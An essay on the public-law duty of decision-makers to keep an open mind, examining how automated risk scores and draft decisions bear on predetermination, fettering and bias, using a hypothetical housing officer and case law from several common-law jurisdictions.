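# What keeping an open mind requires of decision-makers who rely on automated recommendations

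## How courts review official decisions and where automated recommendations enter

Public law governs how ministers, councils, agencies and other public bodies use the powers that legislation gives them. Under it, an official who has a choice to make must keep an open mind until she makes it. She may lean one way beforehand, but she must not settle the matter before considering what people put to her. Courts developed this duty for officials who read papers, heard objections and took advice from colleagues. Many officials now also receive a risk score, a classification or a draft decision from software, sometimes before they have read anything else. Few courts have yet had to decide what an open mind requires of these officials.

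### Discretion and judicial review

The duty to keep an open mind applies when officials exercise discretion, a legal power to choose between outcomes that they must exercise by judging the case. Legislatures confer such powers because they cannot foresee every case. No drafter could list, for example, all the circumstances that make one family's need for a home more urgent than another's. The wording of some statutory tests also calls for an evaluation. *AI and Public Law* (Sales 2025) gives as examples whether a person is "of good character" and whether someone poses a "danger to the community". Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, was lecturing to government lawyers, so his views carry a senior judge's authority but do not bind any court. He says an official with discretion must take individual circumstances into account, decide each case on its merits and be prepared to depart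 from policies or guidelines where appropriate.

A person affected by a public body's decision can ask a court to review it. In judicial review, the court checks whether the body made the decision lawfully, not whether it was the best one. In a housing case, for example, the judge looks for a legal fault rather than asking whether she would have given the family the flat. English law groups these faults into three main categories.

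Illegality covers decisions outside the limits of the official's power. It usually includes using a power for an improper purpose and failing to consider something the statute makes relevant. Two other forms of illegality matter a good deal for software. Fettering means applying a policy or rule so rigidly that the official no longer exercises discretion. Dictation means letting someone or something without the legal power determine the decision. Irrationality means that the outcome is outside the range of reasonable responses. Procedural unfairness means a fault in how the authority reached the decision, such as not hearing the right people, bias in the decision-maker, or not giving reasons where the law required them. In some cases the court also asks whether the decision was proportionate.

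A closed mind can fall under more than one ground of judicial review. Courts mostly treat it as a form of unfairness closely related to bias, but an official's mind may also be closed because she follows a rule blindly or takes instructions from someone else. Australia, Canada and New Zealand inherited the English scheme and have since changed it. Courts in the United States and the European Union work from different legal texts, but they also examine an authority's procedure and reasoning.

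Courts examine how an official decided, even when the result is defensible. One reason is constitutional. The legislature gave the choice to the official, and a judge who retook it would be using a power that nobody gave her. Judges in these cases also ordinarily work from written evidence and hear no witnesses, so they are badly placed to weigh one family's need against a thousand others. The person affected has an interest in the process as well as the result. Sales cites research linking people's acceptance of official decisions to how fair they think the procedure was, and he values the experience of being listened to by a fellow human being. He also quotes the legal scholar Matthew Groves, who lists open-mindedness among the elements of fairness and calls these elements "human responses". An official can therefore reach a sensible result unlawfully, and a refusal that a careful officer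 might also have made is open to challenge if the actual officer never really considered the application.

### Software that advises, sorts or decides

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) divides public authorities' use of AI into automating decisions and providing recommendations on which officials decide. The New Zealand Law Commission, which advises that country's government on law reform, lists four uses: making a final decision; recommending options; supplying scores, predictions or classifications; and filtering or triaging information. For assessing whether a decision-maker has kept an open mind, these uses can be grouped into three arrangements, which differ in what they leave for a person to do.

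An automated recommendation, in the broad sense used here, is a score, classification, proposed outcome or draft that software produces for an official, who then decides each case with that output in view. Sales calls this having a "human in the loop" and thinks it may raise no great difficulty about whether the authority has the power to work this way, but the difficulty lies in what the official does.

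Sorting software determines how closely officials examine a case but does not decide the outcome. Tomlinson and McGurk's *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law* describes a British tool that searches traders' past returns for value added tax, a sales tax, and picks out anomalies such as unusually low declared income for further investigation. Chatbots at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays welfare benefits, and at the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency do a simpler kind of sorting when they prioritise and redirect incoming calls. Sorting appears to preserve officials' discretion, and Sales suggests that the rule against fettering discretion may push authorities towards systems in which software flags cases for a person to examine. The problem is with the cases it does not flag. A trader is glad to escape scrutiny, but a housing applicant loses the chance of careful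 consideration if a clerk spends only a minute on her file, even though nobody chose that outcome for her.

When software decides alone, no official looks at the individual case. The New Zealand Law Commission includes tax assessments and speeding fines among its examples of government work that automation might assist, and much work of that kind requires little judgment. If the power is discretionary, the authority's first question, according to Sales, is whether it has the legal power to make decisions this way at all. That question comes before any about whether the decision-maker kept an open mind.

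A system may fit more than one of these categories. The Department for Work and Pensions has a model that assesses risk on advance payments of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, to prevent fraud. If such a model only picks out claims for a second look, it sorts them, but it also advises if the member of staff reviewing a claim knows why it was picked out. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used a "streaming" tool that gave visa applications a risk rating, and Sales describes the ratings as having a significant effect on the outcomes. The ministry dropped the tool in 2020 after a campaign by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants.

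Nobody has a full count of such systems. In 2024 the National Audit Office, which scrutinises UK public spending, found that government bodies had not yet adopted AI widely but that 70% were piloting it or planning to use it. The position has almost certainly changed in the two years since. According to Tomlinson and McGurk, the government's transparency register now has more than 100 entries. Public Law Project, a legal charity with an independent register, had recorded 55 tools in administrative decision-making as of 2025. The two totals aren't comparable, because the official register includes call-handling chatbots as well as tools that bear directly on a decision. Neither includes systems that nobody has disclosed or discovered. The number of tools is also a poor guide to the number of people affected, because one model can score every claim that a department receives. *Human Rights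 and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them and their rights.

### The officer and the "low priority" score

In a hypothetical case, a housing officer at a council decides which applicants move up the list for a small number of homes. The council's scheme lets her give extra priority where the circumstances justify it. When she opens a new file, she sees a number and the words "low priority" at the top of the screen, above the application. Software has worked these out from the boxes ticked on the form. In a two-page letter below, the applicant explains that she left her last address because of a violent former partner, that he has found out where she is staying, and that she left the box about domestic abuse blank because he used to read her email. The officer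 reads the letter, leaves the priority unchanged and writes two lines of reasons.

Nothing in that sequence is unlawful on its face. Courts accept that an official who takes advice still makes the decision, provided the adviser did not dictate it. The score may even do some good by helping the officer treat like cases alike. But the same record could have come about in several ways. The officer may have weighed the letter and concluded that low priority was still right. She may have settled on low priority before she reached the letter, and read it for confirmation. She may have believed that she could not change the rating, or that her manager would want an explanation if she did. Or she may have assumed that the software had already allowed for the violence, when it had processed only the form. What does the duty to keep an open mind require of her, and how could a court tell which of these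 happened?

The software might have shown her other things besides the score and its label, and each kind of output could close her mind in a different way.

- A score is a number on a scale, say 23 out of 100. It comes without reasons, so it contains nothing to disagree with. The officer has to supply the argument on both sides herself, and she may let the exactness of the number do duty for one. It also gives her a starting point, and she may adjust from it less than the letter warrants.
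- A classification puts the applicant in a category such as "low priority" or "high risk". It turns a small difference in score into a difference in kind and conceals how near the case lay to the line. The officer may then read each new fact in the light of the label.
- A proposed outcome ("no additional priority") answers the very question that the law gave to the officer. She can finish the file by agreeing, while disagreement takes work.
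- Draft reasons arrive as a letter ready to sign. With a plausible justification already in hand, she may check it for mistakes and never ask whether she could have written an equally good letter the other way. The signed letter is also weak evidence of what she thought.
- A summary proposes nothing and does its damage by omission. If the two pages have shrunk to "applicant reports relationship breakdown", the officer may be entirely willing to change her view and never meet the fact that would change it.

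Experiments are needed to show how far people actually respond in these ways. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the general tendency to use an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself.

Sales suggests that an authority could lawfully use such a system where the human decision-maker can show that she exercised meaningful rather than token oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all of the relevant data. He names social housing as an area where people may need to stay in the loop as "safety-valves" for the unusual case. A court could check the officer's authority in the council's rules and find out whether the letter was in her file. Meaningful oversight is much harder to establish, because an officer can open every document and have full power to depart from the score even if she was never going to do so.

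### Why the question is live

Recent legislation leaves much of this unchanged. Huq explains that since 5 February 2026, UK law has required specific safeguards for significant decisions that use personal data and are based solely on automated processing. The person affected can obtain information about the decision, make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. These safeguards do not apply when a human takes a meaningful part in the decision, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. If the housing officer's part counts as meaningful, the applicant must rely chiefly on the ordinary grounds of judicial review.

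Those grounds have had little testing in disputes about AI in administration, very few of which have reached a full judgment in the UK, according to Tomlinson and McGurk. In one of the rare cases on simpler, rule-based automation, the department told the court that losing could disrupt a significant part of its operating model and be very expensive, which suggests that the first major ruling on AI may have large consequences for government. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal landscape for AI "patchy and confused" and asked for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator.

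Two law reform bodies have taken up the subject. The Law Commission's *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform*, which went before Parliament in September 2025, includes a project on automated decision-making in the public sector of England and Wales. The Commission wrote that public law developed to hold human officials to account, and that no specific legal framework governs the state's use of automation to make decisions about the public. It thought that developing one could fairly be called "the most significant current challenge in public law". The project is to begin by scoping significant systems across government and the legal barriers they face, and then turn to general solutions and to work with particular departments. It could lead to an overarching statute, narrower reforms for individual departments, or only a guide to best practice.

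The project seems to be moving slowly. The Law Commission's *Business Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) lists it among 20 projects the Commission was delivering as of April 2026, but the *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) includes neither a consultation paper nor a report on it in the Commission's publication targets for 2026-27.

New Zealand's Minister of Justice asked for a similar review in April 2026. According to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026), the country had no overarching law, standards or guidance on the subject, and agencies were dealing with the legal risks separately, which could produce poor practice in some places and needless caution in others. The terms of reference expressly cover the housing officer's situation, since the Commission will consider whether, and how far, any new legislation or guidance should apply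 to systems that only support, inform or recommend. The review is in progress, with public consultation due in 2027 and a report due by the middle of 2028. In the meantime, a court in either country that has to decide whether a score closed an official's mind will have to start from the tests that judges developed for people who made up their minds without automated help.

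## The legal tests for a closed mind

The tests distinguish predisposition from predetermination. A predisposed decision-maker leans towards an outcome, but evidence or argument can still change her mind. A decision-maker who has predetermined the matter, or has a closed mind, has already decided, and nothing anyone said could change the outcome. How strongly she feels is a separate matter. A councillor who has campaigned for a bypass for ten years may still abandon it when she reads the engineers' report, and an official with no feelings about a file may already have made up his mind.

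### A leaning and a settled view

The Court of Appeal's *National Assembly for Wales v Condron & Anor* (2006) shows how fine the line can be. A developer wanted to dig an opencast mine on a site of about 400 hectares near Merthyr Tydfil. An inspector held a public inquiry and recommended permission, and the decision went to a committee of four Assembly members. Its chair, the minister Carwyn Jones, had a casting vote. The day before the committee met, a protester ran into him and asked whether a mine so close to his sons' school would concern him. By her account, he agreed that it would, but said he was "going to go with the Inspector's Report". They spoke for no more than 90 seconds.

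The High Court quashed the permission. The judge thought the words suggested "a mind made up", although he admitted that this was a very large consequence for a very small remark. The Court of Appeal accepted that the minister had made the remark but restored the permission. Lord Justice Richards distinguished a legitimate predisposition, which is consistent with "a preparedness to consider and weigh relevant factors", from predetermination, where the mind is closed to doing so. He thought the remark fitted a predisposition. The minister had made it without warning, in a tense conversation, after an inspector had found that the benefits would far outweigh the objections. Richards gave more weight to the next day's unusually long meeting, where the committee explored the objections in detail.

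### Councillors and ministers

Elected councillors often announce their views before they vote. In *R (Lewis) v Redcar and Cleveland Borough Council* (2008), a planning committee had approved a large housing and leisure scheme on the council's own land, weeks before local elections. The ruling coalition backed the scheme, and opponents had made it an election issue. The High Court quashed the permission, partly because the coalition's members had voted together so close to polling day. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision. Lord Justice Pill said that the court should judge for itself whether the members had closed minds, or whether the circumstances created such a real risk of closed minds that the public interest required quashing the decision. Lord Justice Rix added that party loyalty or support for a policy was not enough, and that a challenger needed further evidence pointing to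 a closed mind in the making of the decision itself.

Parliament then legislated on the same point in section 25 of the *Localism Act 2011*. Under that section, a court must not find that a decision-maker had, or appeared to have, a closed mind "just because" she had earlier done something that indicated her view. The government's explanatory notes to the Act define predetermination as having a closed mind, so that a person is "unable to apply their judgment fully and properly", and say that a councillor who has campaigned on an issue can still debate it and vote on it. But because of the words "just because", the common law test still applies. A campaign leaflet cannot prove a closed mind by itself, but a court may still find one if, for example, the councillor also refused to open the objectors' letters.

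Section 25 covers elected and co-opted members of councils in England and Wales, as well as members of national park authorities and the Broads Authority. It does not cover council employees, so the housing officer with the "low priority" score could not rely on it. She would have little need to, because she had expressed no view in advance.

The Supreme Court of Canada had reached a similar position earlier, in *Old St. Boniface Residents Association Inc. v. Winnipeg (City)* (1990). A developer wanted land rezoned for high-rise building. A city councillor had taken part in the developer's discussions with the city, keenly supported the project, and urged the council's finance committee to make city land available. He then sat on the committee that recommended the rezoning. The residents' association challenged his participation and lost. The majority held that some prejudgment is inherent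 in a councillor's role. To disqualify him, a challenger had to show that he had prejudged the matter so far that any contrary representations "would be futile". His public statements would meet that test only if they expressed a final opinion that nothing could dislodge. Canadian lawyers usually phrase the test positively, asking whether the councillor was still "amenable to persuasion".

Courts give ministers much the same latitude, even when they decide about one person. In *Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs v Jia Legeng* (2001), an Australian tribunal had found that Mr Jia was of good character despite his conviction for a serious sexual offence. The minister criticised the decision on the radio and said, in effect, that people who had committed serious crimes were not of good character. He then used a personal power to cancel Mr Jia's visa. The High Court of Australia,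 with one judge dissenting, found neither actual nor apparent bias. Chief Justice Gleeson and Justice Gummow defined prejudgment as a state of mind "so committed to a conclusion already formed as to be incapable of alteration", whatever evidence or argument anyone might present. The minister had a firm view about crime and character, but the evidence did not show that he would refuse to consider Mr Jia's own case.

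Justice Hayne, who agreed in the result, divided an allegation of prejudgment into three parts. The challenger claims that the decision-maker has an opinion on a relevant matter, will apply it to the case, and will do so without considering the case afresh on its own facts and arguments. A minister may have an opinion and apply it, as long as he still gives the case that fresh consideration.

New Zealand's leading case is *CREEDNZ Inc v Governor-General* (1981). Ministers who had publicly favoured an aluminium smelter at Aramoana, near Dunedin, advised the Governor-General to fast-track its official consents. A campaign group said the ministers had made up their minds long before. The Court of Appeal dismissed the claim. Justice Cooke thought it naive to suppose that Parliament expected ministers to have no views on such a project until the day they gave their advice. Justice Richardson said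 the group had to prove on the balance of probabilities that the ministers' minds were in fact not open to persuasion, so that if they had addressed the statutory criteria at all, they "simply went through the motions".

### Regulators and tribunals

American courts apply different tests for a closed mind depending on whether an agency is making a general rule or judging a particular party. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was the defendant in both leading cases. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agencies, describes both in *Association of National Advertisers, Inc., et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980).

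*Cinderella Career & Finishing Schools v FTC* (1970) concerned a ruling against a particular party. The FTC accused a school of deceptive advertising, including a claim that its courses qualified students to be airline stewardesses. A hearing officer dismissed the complaint, and the FTC's lawyers appealed to the commissioners. While the appeal was pending, the chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, asked a gathering of newspaper people what they thought of carrying advertisements about "becoming an airline's hostess by attending a charm school". Six months later he took part in the ruling against the school. The court overturned the ruling and sent the case back. For the court, it was enough that a disinterested observer might conclude that Dixon had "in some measure adjudged the facts as well as the law" before hearing the case.

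*Association of National Advertisers* concerned a general rule, proposed by the FTC in 1978, to restrict television advertising aimed at children. The FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had already said in a speech that advertisers exploited children's credulousness and that sugared foods might harm them. Trade associations, later joined by Kellogg, asked a court to remove him from the proceeding. The district court applied *Cinderella* and ruled for them, but the D.C. Circuit reversed. It held that removing a commissioner from a rulemaking required a "clear and convincing showing" that he had "an unalterably closed mind on matters critical to the disposition of the proceeding". Pertschuk had argued for a legal theory in his speech, but he had also said that the FTC must hear from parents, teachers and dentists and be "rigorous and open-minded".

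A closed mind is much easier to show under *Cinderella*, where an observer need only suspect that the official has partly prejudged the facts, than under the rulemaking test, where a challenger needs strong proof that nothing will change the official's mind. *Little Sisters of the Poor v Pennsylvania* (2020) made it less certain how much of the rulemaking test survives, because the US Supreme Court declined to examine an agency's final rules for open-mindedness.

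In Canada the standard can change within one proceeding. *Newfoundland Telephone Co v Newfoundland* (1992) concerned Andy Wells, a consumer advocate whom the province had appointed to its public utilities board. While the board was investigating a telephone company's costs, Wells publicly attacked the pay and pensions of the company's executives. The Supreme Court of Canada would have tolerated these remarks during the investigation unless they showed a mind so closed that submissions would be futile. For the period after the board ordered a hearing, the court applied the stricter standard of a reasonable apprehension of bias. It asked whether an informed person, thinking the matter through, would conclude that Wells was unlikely to decide fairly. Because Wells had kept talking to the press during the hearing, the court found that he failed this test and declared the board's order void.

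### Why the standard varies

The law is lenient towards councillors for democratic reasons. People vote for candidates partly because of what they promise to do, and a rule that disqualified the winners from doing it would make the vote pointless. Voters can also remove a councillor whose decisions they dislike. Much the same applies to a minister, who answers to parliament and holds a power that the legislature deliberately gave to a politician. This leniency disadvantages objectors. They may speak for an hour to members who promised the scheme in their manifesto, and can challenge the result only by proving that nothing they said could have changed those members' minds.

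A regulator's commissioners are unelected, and the D.C. Circuit justified leniency towards them by the nature of their work. The statute required the FTC to publish a proposed rule with its reasons before inviting comment, so commissioners had to form a provisional view. In a concurring opinion, Judge Leventhal thought it would be absurd for an agency to put an industry through a rulemaking without first believing that something was wrong. Rulemaking also deals with general questions, such as whether young children understand advertising, which officials answer partly by prediction and policy judgment. A case about whether one school lied about its courses concerns what somebody did, and the person accused needs a judge who has not already decided that question.

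An official's title is therefore only a rough guide to which standard applies. FTC commissioners face one standard when they make rules and another when they judge a company, and Wells faced two standards within a few months. Courts look at what the official is doing at the time, to whom, and based on what kind of facts.

The housing officer's work is closer to the adjudication in *Cinderella* than to the rulemaking on children's television, although she is not a tribunal and holds no hearing. She decides what has happened to one applicant and what that applicant needs, and she is not an elected politician with a manifesto. A Canadian case about officials of her rank supports applying the stricter test to her. In *Baker v Canada* (1999), a junior immigration officer wrote hostile notes about a woman who was asking to stay in the country, and a senior officer relied on them to refuse her.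 The Supreme Court of Canada applied the apprehension-of-bias standard to both officers because both had played a significant part in the decision.

But a stricter standard does not require the officer to begin with an empty mind. Counsel in *Condron* suggested that courts had tolerated predispositions only to make room for democratic politics. Lord Justice Richards replied that this might explain some of the cases, but the distinction between predisposition and predetermination still held. An officer does nothing wrong by reading a colleague's advice first and leaning towards it.

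### Personal interest and the appearance of bias

In *Old St. Boniface*, the Supreme Court of Canada treated a personal interest in the result as a separate ground from a closed mind. A councillor is disqualified if he has an interest beyond the one he shares with other citizens and a reasonably well-informed person would conclude that it might influence him. A councillor who owned shares in the development, for example, could not save the decision by showing that he had listened carefully and was open to persuasion. The councillor in the case had no such interest. He supported the development because he thought it was good for the area, so the only question was whether he had prejudged it.

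Courts also distinguish actual bias, which concerns what was in the official's mind, from apparent bias, which concerns what a sensible outsider would think of the circumstances. The English test for apparent bias, from *Porter v Magill* (2001), is whether a fair-minded and informed observer would conclude that there was a real possibility of bias. This imaginary observer is "neither complacent nor unduly sensitive or suspicious", in the words of a later House of Lords case that the Court of Appeal quoted in *Condron*. A claimant who relies on apparent bias therefore does not have to prove what the official was thinking.

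In practice the two inquiries overlap more than this suggests, because courts assume the observer knows a good deal. The High Court judge in *Condron* ignored the evidence about the committee's meeting, reasoning that an observer could not have known about a private meeting. The Court of Appeal held that he was wrong, because the court must look at all the circumstances that appear from the material before it. The protester's own impression of the minister's remark carried no weight.

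Countries differ on how much appearances matter when a decision-maker is accused of having a closed mind. Justice Richardson in *CREEDNZ* required proof that the ministers' minds were actually closed. Lord Justice Pill in *Lewis* gave appearances less weight for councillors than for judges. Appearances matter a great deal for tribunals and formal hearings, as Dixon and Wells found.

### A mind closed by a tool

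The officials in these cases all had a view, and most had announced it. Suppose instead that the housing officer has no opinion about the applicant, no policy to defend and nothing to gain. She adopts the "low priority" rating before reading the letter about the violence, and has decided that nothing in it will count against the rating. Does she have a closed mind in the legal sense, or is this a different kind of fault?

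This officer's mind appears closed under the wording of the tests. Judges have defined a closed mind as one that can no longer be persuaded, and have said little about the cause. Representations to this officer would be futile, in the language of *Old St. Boniface*. If she does read the letter, she will be "going through the motions", as Justice Richardson put it. The applicant loses the same chance to persuade the officer that she would lose if the officer disliked her.

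Bias in law also extends beyond hostility and self-interest. In *Gillies v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2006), the House of Lords considered the case of a doctor who sat on a disability appeal tribunal and also wrote medical reports for the benefits authorities. The claimant feared that the doctor would favour reports by others who did the same work. The claim failed on its facts, but the Lords accepted that it was proper to ask whether there was a real possibility that she would not weigh those reports objectively against the other evidence. An official who trusts an automated score more than is warranted makes a similar mistake. The Canadian test also covers unconscious unfairness, so it would apply to an officer who sincerely believes she is neutral.

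A High Court judge's comment in *Condron* gives some support to the idea that a person can predetermine a case by committing herself to somebody else's answer. The minister said that he had not yet read the inspector's report when he met the protester. According to the Court of Appeal, the judge thought this did not help the minister, because if he meant to follow the report without knowing what was in it, that "would in no way weaken the allegation". The Court of Appeal disagreed with the judge's reading of the evidence and thought such a position "inherently very strange", so the judge's comment has little authority as precedent. The position would not be strange among officials who work with software, because an officer who habitually follows the score has committed herself before it appears.

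The comparison with *Condron* also favours the applicant because the inspector had held a public inquiry and heard the objectors, so a minister who leaned towards his report was favouring the view of someone who had listened to them. The housing software had processed only the form, and a strong leaning towards its rating is harder to excuse while nobody has considered the letter.

A lawyer for the council would first reply that predetermination means deciding too early. An official who reads everything, looks at the score last and agrees with it has not done that. Even a quick decision is not too early if there was nothing left to consider. This defence works for some officers, but not for one who adopts the rating before reading the letter.

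The council could also argue that she never formed the "conclusion" the judges meant in *Jia Legeng*, because she has no opinion about the applicant and is merely deferring to a source. Justice Hayne's analysis, too, begins with an opinion that the decision-maker holds. The reply is that she acquired an opinion when she accepted the rating, and from then on refused to consider the case afresh. The council's argument is stronger for the officer who follows the score out of habit, because before she opens the file she has settled how she will reach an answer but not what it will be.

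A more practical difficulty is that the tests for apparent bias depend on evidence an observer can see. Pertschuk made a speech and Carwyn Jones spoke to a protester, but an officer who silently accepts a score makes no remark that could be held against her, and courts presume that officials act properly until someone shows otherwise. If judges responded by treating a score as suspicious in itself, they would cast doubt on every decision an official makes with advice in front of her. *Cinderella*'s phrase "in some measure" would be especially risky here, because anyone who sees a recommendation first has arguably begun to judge the facts.

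*Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for the UK public sector, treats uncritical reliance on an algorithm as a problem of fettering and improper delegation. It argues that an official who blindly trusts an in-house algorithm ties her discretion to it, while one who blindly trusts an outside company's software hands her discretion to that company. The guide concludes that such reliance "probably amounts to a breach" of the rules against both. It also examines policing, immigration, welfare and healthcare in six countries, including the United States, Australia and Canada, and finds that the procedural fairness of automation bias had not been a major concern in any of them, though it expects litigation over public-sector algorithms to grow.

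Their classification has the advantage that a claimant who alleges fettering or dictation has to show only that the officer did not exercise the discretion, and does not have to show prejudice or what an observer would have thought. But the grounds can overlap, and the closed-mind cases do not require a court to choose between them. Zerilli and colleagues themselves report some evidence that officials follow an algorithm selectively, when it confirms what they already suspected. An officer who does this has brought her own view to the file and used the score to stop thinking about it, so the ordinary tests for a closed mind cover her without being extended.

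Whether an officer has predetermined a case probably depends on when her mind closed, not on what closed it. If she accepts a rating before considering the applicant's submission, and would not let anything in it change the result, she has predetermined the case even though she had no stake in it and no earlier opinion. If she accepts the rating provisionally and then reads the submission to check the rating, she is only predisposed. A careful claimant would also plead fettering and dictation, because the officer may truthfully say that she would have listened to a good argument, and a court that believed her could still find that she had let the software decide.

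## Whether a decision-maker must be ready to change a view

An officer who kept a "low priority" rating may tell a court that she would have changed her mind if given a good reason, though the file records no such change. Whether her answer is good enough depends on what an open mind requires. It might require that she be able to change her view, that she be disposed to change it if given good reason, or that she actually change it.

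### Able, disposed or actually changed

Being able to change a view is the least demanding requirement. The housing officer meets it if the council's rules and software let her alter the rating and she is capable of thinking it wrong. Some judges have used the language of ability. Two members of the High Court of Australia, for example, wrote of a mind "incapable of alteration", but hardly anyone's mind is literally like that. An officer who could raise an applicant's priority but would not do it for anyone has a closed mind, even though she is able to change her view.

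The judges' tests make better sense as tests of disposition. A disposition is a fact about what someone would do in certain conditions, and it can exist without ever showing, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. An officer with the right disposition would raise the priority if she found a good reason in the file, though she may go through a week of files without finding one. The reason has to be good. An officer who gives way to whichever applicant writes the angriest letter changes her mind often, but she is not open-minded, because the merits of what people tell her don't affect her decisions.

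Requiring a decision-maker to change her view would be absurd, since she could never lawfully keep a first impression that was correct. Courts can end up imposing that requirement if they treat an unchanged decision as proof of a closed mind. Judge Buckley avoided this for the D.C. Circuit in *Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety v. Federal Highway Administration* (1994). In March 1992 the agency, which set eyesight standards for American lorry drivers, announced that drivers with poor sight in one eye could apply for waivers. It asked for comments only in June, after criticism, and received about fifty, four of them hostile. It confirmed the scheme four days after comments closed, with less than a page of discussion. The challengers complained that it had changed nothing in response to the comments.

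The court put the burden on the agency to show that it had considered the comments with "a mind that is open to persuasion". Buckley wrote that revisions suggest an open mind, but a lack of them does not prove otherwise. He found that the agency had met its burden because it gave a reasoned answer to each of the four objections. The agency still lost the case, because it had no data to support its finding that the waivers were safe.

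### The argument from the point of a hearing

The main argument for requiring the disposition starts from the right to be heard:

1. The law gives the person affected a chance to make representations before the official decides.
2. The purpose of that chance is to let the representations influence the decision.
3. Representations cannot influence an official who would keep her view whatever good reasons she heard.
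4. A duty to hear someone includes whatever the hearing needs in order to serve its purpose.
5. So the official must be disposed to change her view if she hears a good reason.

The argument assumes that the person affected gets a hearing. This is true of the housing applicant, whose council invites her to explain her circumstances, but legislatures sometimes let an agency act without hearing anyone. The argument does not apply to those decisions. An official with discretion must still judge each case on its merits, though, and it is hard to see how they could do that if no fact about the case could change their mind.

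Hearings have purposes besides influencing the decision. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) collects the reasons scholars have given for making American agencies answer the public. Agencies decide with better information, they have to state their justifications in a form that people can evaluate, and those who lose receive an explanation and some assurance that the government took them seriously. An official who was unwilling to change a view could still give an explanation, which might help the applicant challenge the decision, so the hearing would have some value. But the assurance would be false, and an applicant who discovered this might fairly think she would have been better off if nobody had asked for her letter. The premise is therefore defensible if it claims only that influencing the decision is one purpose of a hearing, and that some of the others depend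 on it.

Representations cannot change an outcome that an official has already settled on, but they can influence other parts of the decision. A minister who would approve a mine whatever the objectors told him might still accept their evidence about lorry routes and attach conditions, so a court would have to ask which of his views was fixed. An official facing a hopeless application will refuse it, as anyone would, but representations could still influence her. Her mind is closed only if she would have refused even when given a good reason to grant it.

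The premise most open to dispute is that a duty to hear includes whatever makes the hearing effective. Even if a hearing needs a receptive official, a court may have no authority to require one. A legislature might prefer to rely on requirements that courts can easily check, such as a comment period and a duty to publish reasons, and accept that some officials will go through the procedure with their minds made up. The US Supreme Court read rulemaking law roughly this way in 2020.

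### The test that the Supreme Court rejected

The dispute concerned coverage of contraception in employers' health plans. American law requires many of these plans to cover preventive care for women, and official guidelines have counted contraception as such care since 2011. In 2017 three government departments widened the exemptions for employers with religious or moral objections, using interim final rules, which take effect at once and invite comments afterwards. The final rules of November 2018 left the exemptions largely intact, and Pennsylvania and New Jersey challenged those rules.

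The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions, normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for both states, held that the departments had no good excuse for skipping this stage and that taking comments later did not correct the error. The court looked for a "flexible and open-minded attitude" towards those comments and found none, because the departments had changed little of substance and had repeated their original reasons.

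The Third Circuit also thought that the interim rules had changed the question the departments were asking. They should have been asking whether to create the exemptions, but by the time anyone could comment, they were asking whether to depart from the interim rules. Similarly, a housing officer who sees the rating before the application is likely to ask whether the letter justifies departing from "low priority", when the scheme requires her to ask what priority the applicant should have.

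The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Thomas, writing for five of the nine justices in *Little Sisters of the Poor Saints Peter and Paul Home v. Pennsylvania* (2020), declined to apply the open-mindedness test. The Court had held since *Vermont Yankee* (1978) that the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) sets the maximum procedure that courts may demand of agencies making rules. Thomas counted the test among the procedures that judges had added without authority, and asked instead whether the departments had met the Act's "objective criteria". He found that they had, because they gave notice of what they proposed and why, allowed 60 days for comments, published a statement of the rules' basis and purpose, and waited more than 30 days before the rules took effect. The blunter statement that the test "has no basis in the APA" fairly describes his reasoning, but it comes from the syllabus, a summary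 that FindLaw prints before the opinions.

The Act's wording supports an objection to that reasoning. The Act requires agencies to issue their statement of basis and purpose "after consideration of the relevant matter presented", words that Thomas left out when he listed its requirements. If an official whom nothing could persuade has not really considered what people sent her, the open-mindedness test has some basis in the statute.

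The decision leaves most of the argument about hearings intact. Thomas held that courts could not add a requirement of openness to a statute that omits it, which concerns judicial power under one American Act. He did not deny that comments do more good when the agency is open to them. His objection has little force in England, where judges have long read duties of fairness into statutes that are silent about procedure. Even in the United States, the ruling concerns general rules. In decisions about individuals, as Levin notes, courts apply the constitutional guarantee of due process largely to secure fair treatment for the particular person. A benefits official who had decided a claim before reading it could not safely rely on *Little Sisters*.

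### The duties that remain

When making rules, agencies must still consider significant comments and respond to them, as the Supreme Court stated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). Levin points out that the Act requires consideration but does not explicitly require a reply. The Court thus endorsed a duty the Act does not state, five years before it refused to do the same for open-mindedness. One justification for requiring replies is that an agency must consider a comment in order to answer it. A similar case could be made for requiring an open mind, but courts can check a reply much more easily than an official's attitude, and American judges have been reluctant to question officials about their thinking since *United States v. Morgan* (1941).

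Courts commonly treat a comment as significant if it is relevant and if adopting it would require a change in the rule. Agencies need not answer comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long document, but they cannot meet their duty just by declaring that they have considered everything. Judges can disagree about how to apply these standards. Two appeals courts examined the same comment from the New York Land Conservancy on a tax rule about conservation donations. One thought that the Treasury had not answered it fully enough, and the other thought it too vague to need an answer. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court halted a federal air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to answer one objection properly. Four dissenting justices thought that only one comment in a very large file had raised the point, and ambiguously at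 best.

Levin discusses a proposal by another scholar, Daniel Deacon, that courts ask whether a comment might have changed the agency's mind. Levin replies that almost any comment might have, and that officials are the best judges of what was in their own minds. He would instead ask whether the agency could reasonably have failed to take account of the comment. That question is about the comment's strength, which a judge can assess from the documents.

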